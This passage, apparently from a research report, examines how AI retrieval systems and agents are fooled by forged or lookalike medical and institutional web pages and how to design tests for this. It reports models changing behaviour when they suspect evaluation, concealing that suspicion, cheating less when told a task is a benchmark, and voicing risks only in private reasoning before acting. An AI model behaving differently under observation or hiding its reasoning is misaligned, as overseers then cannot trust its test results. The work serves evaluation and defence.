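The method can fail when a forger publishes near-identical pages. Suppose a forger writes two such pages about warfarin. The squared distance is 0.02 between the two forged pages and 1 between each of them and the hospital's page. The estimated distance from the truth is ½ × (0.02 + 1 − 1), or 0.01, for each forged page, and ½ × (1 + 1 − 0.02), or 0.99, for the hospital's. Each forged page therefore gets a credibility score of 100, and the hospital's page gets about 1. Adila and colleagues acknowledge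 that their method can fail when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable. They consider this rare, but a forger who targets a particular question can cause it.

A close copy of the hospital's page shares nearly all its text with the original, so the method would probably give both a high score. A system should first group pages that have the same owner or nearly the same text, and count each group once.

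### Hard cases

If an intruder edits Riverside's real website, the altered page still passes every check of the address, certificate and register. The system could keep dated copies of official pages and hold back a sudden reversal of medical advice until a second source, such as the medicines regulator, supports it. This would delay some genuine updates. During the delay, it would be safer to tell the patient that the page has recently changed and suggest asking a pharmacist before taking both medicines.

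An attacker may also take over only part of an official domain. NHS England's *Off-infrastructure delegation of sub-domains* warns that when an NHS organisation hands control of an nhs.uk name to servers outside the health service's own network, attackers could hijack the name and pose as an NHS provider.

Expired domains are less dangerous under restricted endings. A scammer can't simply buy a lapsed .gov name, because CISA would check whether the new applicant was eligible. For domains with unrestricted endings, a register should record when it last confirmed each address and check again when the domain's ownership changes. Reorganisations also leave old names behind. NHS England's *Domain and record naming* reports that the 2013 replacement of primary care trusts left 1,071 defunct domains to migrate and remove. A register that still listed them could verify pages as coming from bodies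 that no longer existed.

Official websites sometimes host other people's words, such as comments on a patient forum or documents uploaded to a public consultation, so a matching domain doesn't make a page the institution's own advice. The register could record which sections the institution edits, so that the system accepts a page under /advice but not one under /forum. The Public Suffix List doesn't solve this, because it separates users with their own subdomains but not users who share a single website.

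The opposite problem arises when genuine text appears at another organisation's address. NHS England's naming rules are also available at nhsd-proxy.openprescribing.net, which is outside nhs.uk. An exact comparison of domains would report a mismatch even though the text is the NHS's own. The system could look for the same text on the official site, or for a link from that site to the outside page. A link from the outside page to the real organisation proves nothing, since the imitation CDC site also linked to the agency's real social media accounts.

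Small private clinics often can't use a restricted domain ending and may not appear in any register. For them, the system should report "no record" and treat it as missing information, not as a failed check. It could still use the clinic's page for opening hours, as long as it tells the patient it couldn't confirm who published them. If a health regulator publishes the web addresses of its licensed clinics, the system could match even a clinic that opened last month.

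In countries where no public body keeps such a list, most genuine institutions would have no record. A model that treated a missing record as suspicious would reject hospitals in those countries far more often than those in the United States or Britain. The system could instead combine weaker evidence, such as links from a health ministry, a medical association and a university. It should check that these sources are independent, since all three may have copied the address from one outdated directory.

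### Who should keep the register?

No single organisation is well placed to list every institution. CISA can verify American government bodies, and NHS England can verify British health services, but neither could judge which of two private clinics in Brazil is genuine. A retrieval system would do better to combine registers from regulators and governments, and to record which one supplied each address. If an AI company kept the only list, it could leave out institutions by mistake or for commercial reasons, and outsiders might never notice.

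A serious objection is that registers favour established institutions. A large hospital has staff to fill in the forms and keep its entry up to date, while a new charity may not know that the register exists. If chatbots mostly cite confirmed publishers, the charity loses readers, even when its advice is better. Fees would make this worse, which is one reason to make registration free, as it is for .gov.

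The system can limit the harm by using the register only to check identity. A patient's blog that is presented as one makes no institutional claim, so it needs no entry. Yao and colleagues filtered by apparent authority, which improved accuracy in their tests but does not verify a source's identity. If the system used the register to measure quality, it would rate a careless hospital above a careful independent researcher just because the hospital had an entry.

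Whoever edits the register could also make a legitimate institution look unconfirmed by removing its address. A government might do this to a hospital or charity that criticised it. A public record of every change, like the logs for website certificates, would let the institution notice the removal and challenge it. The system could also keep the previous entry, marked as disputed, until an independent body has heard the challenge.

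## What evaluations would catch the failures?

A system that follows the six-step procedure should use the warfarin page at riverside-hospital.example, not the altered copy at riverside-hospitai.example. To check this, a tester has to give the system both pages under conditions where only the address can explain a difference between its answers. Each published test covers part of this.

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest evaluations, comes close to everyday use. It rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones on local servers, then gave six recent models ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. The models took the scam's final step, such as paying a deposit, in 11% to 35% of attempts. On sites that impersonated a brand or an authority, the range was 10% to 23%. When the researchers asked directly whether a site was a scam, the models identified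 97% of the scams, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them. A test that only has models classify sites would therefore miss most of these failures.

The table shows what this test and seven others vary. "Bundled" means that several features change together, so the test can't separate their effects.

| Test | Named source | Official style | Address | Ranking | Genuine counterparts | Chance to verify |
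|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Yes | No | Genuine sites only | Both orders | No forgeries | Not in the controlled swap |
| Chen and colleagues | Bundled | Bundled | Bundled | Yes, for one model | Small side test | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues | No | No | No | Fixed, last | No | Yes |
| Shah and Ozgur | No | No | No | Fixed, first | No | Yes |
| Kong and colleagues | No | No | Subdomain and path only | No | No | No |
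| Yao and colleagues | Yes | Page text shown or hidden | Genuine sites only | No | No forgeries | No |
| Kanaan and colleagues | No | Scam cues added | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wu and colleagues | No | Fake trust signals removed | Shown or hidden | No | Yes, but unmatched | Side test |

When Wu and colleagues hid the address from the models they tested, the deception rate rose by only 2 percentage points, which could be chance. Only 3.2% of the responses that flagged a scam cited the address alone. This suggests that the models made little use of addresses, although hiding an address is different from replacing it with a lookalike. Two of the models were also explicitly allowed to consult other websites, and neither did so in 100 attempts. A test therefore has to record whether a system verifies a source when it can.

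Four searches of arXiv on 6 December 2026, covering papers from 2025 onwards, found no test that serves the same page under both a genuine web address and a lookalike. Such a test may exist elsewhere, including inside a company.

The closest design is the source swap by Song and colleagues. They took pairs of items that met the same requirements, replaced every mention of the source in the text with "the website", and showed the source only in the address field. They then swapped the addresses and ran both versions in both orders, so each item appeared once with each address in each position. Replacing one of the genuine addresses with a lookalike would make this a test of impersonation.

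### Eight conditions

The proposed test has eight conditions, which vary whether the claim is true or false, whether the address is genuine or a lookalike, and whether the page looks official or plain. The question in every condition is what Riverside Hospital advises about taking ibuprofen with warfarin.

The official version has a formal layout, staff credentials and the words "official website". The plain version gives the same advice under the hospital's name but lacks those features. The correct response is the same for both, so four rows cover all eight conditions.

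| Claim | Address | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| True | Genuine | Give the advice as the hospital's |
| True | Lookalike | Look for the official page before crediting the hospital |
| False | Genuine | Report that the hospital's site gives this advice, and warn that it conflicts with medical evidence |
| False | Lookalike | Reject the page, and give the official advice |

The most important comparison uses the same text at two web addresses. If the wording, layout and position in the results are identical, any consistent difference in how often the system credits the text to the hospital must come from the address. The tester has to remove links and email addresses from the text because they could reveal the domain.

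Suppose a system credits the hospital at these rates:

| Appearance | Genuine address | Lookalike address | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
| Plain | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

This system relies somewhat on the address, but much less when the page looks official. The fix would be to make it rely on the address more.

Changing only the claim shows whether the system uses its medical knowledge. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* sets a useful standard by swapping the high and low reliability labels on a set of evidence, keeping the text and sources fixed, and requiring the verdict on the claim to stay the same. Likewise, moving the warfarin page to another address should change whom the answer credits, but not whether it treats ibuprofen as safe. That standard doesn't suit a claim about a clinic's telephone number,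 because the page's address may be the only evidence of whether the number is right. The test should include both kinds of claim, with separate results for each.

The test has to include the false claim at a genuine address. Without it, a system that accepts everything at a listed address would get a perfect score, then repeat an intruder's edit or the vaccine statement on the CDC's own site. If every genuine page were true and every lookalike false, a system could also pass by recognising false medical claims without checking the address, and the tester couldn't tell which method it had used.

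Evaluators should run each condition in two forms. In the first, the model receives one page, its address and the hospital's entry in a register. This tests whether the model can use the evidence. In the second, the model has to find the register on its own. A model that passes only the first form can use the evidence when given it but doesn't look for it.

### What to measure

- **False acceptance.** The share of lookalike trials in which the answer presents the page as the hospital's, or the agent acts on it.
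- **False rejection.** The share of genuine trials in which the system refuses the page or won't credit the hospital. Reporting the hospital's false advice with a warning doesn't count as a rejection.
- **Checking.** The share of trials in which the system looked up the official address before it answered. The tester should take this from the log of searches and page visits, not from the model's account of what it did.
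- **Warning.** The share of trials in which the user received a warning that named the actual problem.
- **Stated confidence.** The system's stated chance of being right, compared with how often it is right. A system that is 90% confident and right 20% of the time is overconfident by 70 points.

An evaluation should count a warning only if it names the problem, because general suspicion can look like detection. The models that Wu and colleagues tested stopped and warned the user in 1,700 attempts, but 817 of those warnings came before any of the decisive evidence was on the screen. The evaluation should also check that the warning reached the user. In 220 of the 492 attempts where a scam succeeded, the model had mentioned a specific risk before it went ahead, often only in its private reasoning.

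Kanaan and colleagues found that asking for a credibility rating first made models safer, so the tester should ask for confidence after the model answers.

Yes-or-no scores can miss partial influence. Chen and colleagues also scored how far each answer moved towards the attacker's goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they planted an institution, a review and a forum post that cited one another, 15% of the attacks that failed to win a recommendation still moved the answer by at least 0.3.

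### Separating discrimination from suspicion

Suppose three systems each face 100 forged pages and 100 genuine ones.

| System | Forged pages rejected | Genuine pages rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Very suspicious | 99 | 60 | 2.07 |
| Careful checker | 90 | 10 | 2.56 |

On the forgeries alone, the system that rejects everything scores 100% and the careful checker comes last. The measure d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, reverses that order:

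d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of forged pages the system rejects, and F is the share of genuine pages it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. For the careful checker, d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56. A system that rejects forged and genuine pages at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, testers usually add 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total, which turns 100 out of 100 into 100.5 out of 101.

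A second number, the criterion, measures suspicion:

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

It is 0 for the careful checker and −1.29 for the very suspicious system. The more negative it is, the more readily a system rejects pages of any kind.

These formulas show more clearly how the defences that Kanaan and colleagues tried affected the models, if failing to carry out a request counts as rejecting it. The fraud warning raised Gemini 3.6 Flash's rejections from 71% to 93% of forged notices, and from 11% to 52% of genuine ones. Its d′ fell from 1.78 to 1.43, while its criterion moved from 0.34 to −0.76. The warning made the model more likely to reject notices of both kinds, but no better at telling them apart. By contrast, training on pairs raised Gemma-2-9B's d′ without a rating question from about 0.5 to about 2.5. The second figure is imprecise because the trained model rejected only about 1% of genuine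 requests. If the true share were 2%, d′ would be 2.2, still a large gain.

When Kanaan and colleagues made a similar separation using the models' credibility ratings, the warning did improve discrimination. But the models did not act on the notices more accurately, so a tester should calculate d′ from a system's actions rather than its ratings.

### How many trials?

If a system fails as often as Netcraft found malicious links in AI answers (1.7%), the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent queries is:

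1 − (1 − 0.017)ⁿ

The chance of seeing at least one failure reaches 95% at 175 queries. A tester who tries only 50 has a 58% chance, and could easily conclude that there is no problem.

When a test finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. The upper 95% bound is the rate p at which n trials would all pass only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, that gives p ≈ 3/n. The bound is therefore about 3% after 100 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

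Small samples make some published results less certain than they look. Chen and colleagues found that the forged institution never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they tried it on only 44 queries, so its true success rate could be as high as about 7%. Two models that Wu and colleagues tested never mistook a legitimate website for a scam, but the test included only 53 legitimate sites, so the models' true false alarm rates could be as high as nearly 6%.

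Other aims need different numbers:

| Aim | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| See at least one failure at a 1.7% rate, with 95% probability | 175 |
| Estimate a 1.7% rate to within half a percentage point | About 2,570 |
| Detect a fall from 1.7% to 0.85%, with 80% probability | About 2,700 for each system |
| Detect a 10-point effect of the address (90% against 80%), with 80% probability | About 200 for each address |

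The eight-condition design needs only about 50 trials per condition for the last row, or 400 in total, because every trial has either a genuine address or a lookalike. Testing whether official appearance changes the address effect by 10 points takes about four times as many trials.

All these figures assume independent trials. Ten questions about one hospital are less informative than one question about each of ten hospitals, because a system that recognises the hospital's address will tend to get all ten right. If m questions share an institution and their results have correlation ρ, the tester should divide the total number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 hospitals, ten questions each and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 200 trials are equivalent to about 54 independent ones. Repeating one question has the same drawback. Shah and Ozgur ran each question ten times per condition,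 which measures how much a model's answers vary but adds no new questions.

### Keeping the test separate from the training

A model trained on the test's own pages could score well by remembering them. The tester should keep the final set private and use it once, after the developer has stopped changing the system. The tester should also decide in advance what the training set will leave out:

- **Institutions.** All of a hospital's pages, genuine and forged, go on the same side. If the main site is in training and the patient portal is in the test, the model may simply remember the name.
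- **Countries.** A system trained on British and American hospitals might learn to trust nhs.uk and .gov. Hospitals in Brazil or Kenya would expose that shortcut.
- **Imitation types.** Training could use misspellings, and the test could use added words or a trusted name in the subdomain, a change that URLGuard's test didn't make.

Changing the hospital, the country and the type of imitation one at a time, before changing all three together, helps show where a system is weak. If it scores 90% on new hospitals, 85% on new countries and 50% on new imitation types, the developer knows to work on imitation types. The test also needs unfamiliar genuine addresses, such as that of an outside booking service, or it will miss the false rejections that new forgeries tend to provoke.

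Near-identical pages can undermine the split. Wu and colleagues kept only one website per template or campaign, and a tester should do the same before dividing the data. Some of their fake trust signals appeared only on scam sites, so a model trained on that collection might learn that a badge means fraud. In the eight-condition design, by contrast, badges appear equally often at both kinds of address.

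### Invented hospitals and shared errors

An invented hospital is safe to imitate, and no model can know its advice from memory. But no real register lists it, so a system that checks properly would find no record for either the genuine page or the copy. The tester therefore has to supply a register that lists the hospital and a simulated web where other sites link to it. Even then, models may treat an unknown hospital differently from a famous one, so about half the cases should use real institutions inside a closed test environment. For those cases, the tester can first ask each question without a page and exclude the ones the model already answers, much as Shah and Ozgur did.

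A language model that grades the answers can share the tested model's mistakes. If both mistake a lookalike for the hospital's site, the grader will mark a false acceptance as correct. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to write the attacks and grade the answers, and also tested it. On a sample, its grades fully matched those of another company's model, but the two models could both be wrong. Wu and colleagues compared their grader's judgements with people's on 111 responses and found high agreement (0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

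The eight-condition test needs less judgement, because the tester assigned every address and knows which are genuine. Software can detect an agent's false acceptances from its action log. Only written answers need a grader, to decide whether they credit the hospital and what they warn about. The grader should be given the correct address and come from a different developer than the model being tested, and people should check a random sample of its decisions.

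### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may take more care than it would with a real patient. The UK government's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

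If a model doesn't say that it suspects a test, that is weak evidence that it suspects nothing. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that added one line to a task, saying it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. None of this evidence concerns forged sources, but a model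 that expects a trick would probably reject more pages, both genuine and forged.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that developers should report how much awareness changes behaviour, as well as how often it occurs. A tester can do this by running the eight conditions with and without a line that announces a test. A large difference would mean that the scores are a poor guide to ordinary use. A small one is harder to interpret, since the model may have suspected a test both times. Realistic requests help, as does comparing the results with how the same product answers the public.

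### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of forgeries measures resistance to attackers who don't adapt, but a real forger can keep rewriting a page until it works. The developer should therefore freeze the system and give a separate team a set number of attempts to improve each forgery. Publishing the false acceptance rate after 1, 5 and 20 attempts would show how quickly the protection weakens as attempts increase. Kong and colleagues' published scores mix first attempts with rewritten ones.

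The attacking team should also be allowed to plant supporting pages, since Chen and colleagues found that a forgery works better when other sources seem to agree with it. The team shouldn't be able to edit the register unless the evaluation is testing the register's security.

### Live audits without harmful pages

An auditor can also test public chatbots without forging anything, by asking ordinary questions about real hospitals, saving the answers and comparing every link with the hospitals' official web addresses. Dong and colleagues did something similar with search engines. They classed 380 of 8,933 top-ranked results for realistic queries (4.3%) as content farms or other low-credibility sites. The auditor should record the date, country and product version, because Podqi's figures nearly halved within a month. Any malicious page should be reported to the hospital and the site's host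 before the results are published.

This kind of audit shows how often forgeries reach users, but it finds too few to show how a system handles them. To test that, the tester can insert forged pages into the search results without publishing them on the web. Chen and colleagues built software that stands in for the search engine. It returns stored copies of real results with the forged page inserted, and passes unrelated queries to a live search. They registered no deceptive domains and published no attack pages. The software can present a page as coming from riverside-hospitai.example even though nobody owns that address. Not having to register the domain also avoids a legal risk, since an English court has treated registering a well-known name as passing off in itself.

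Dong and colleagues excluded commercial chatbots because outsiders usually can't insert pages into the results those products use. The chatbots' developers are able to insert them, and could let an independent auditor choose the pages and keep the answer key.

Evaluations that involve payments and logins need the same care. Wu and colleagues ran their main tests on local copies of the scam sites, using invented user details and payments that moved no money.

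Researchers also have to decide what to publish, because a collection of effective forgeries could show attackers what works. Chen and colleagues published their code, harmless queries and overall results, but share the full attack documents only with people who agree not to deploy them. This restriction also makes the forgeries less likely to end up in a future model's training text.
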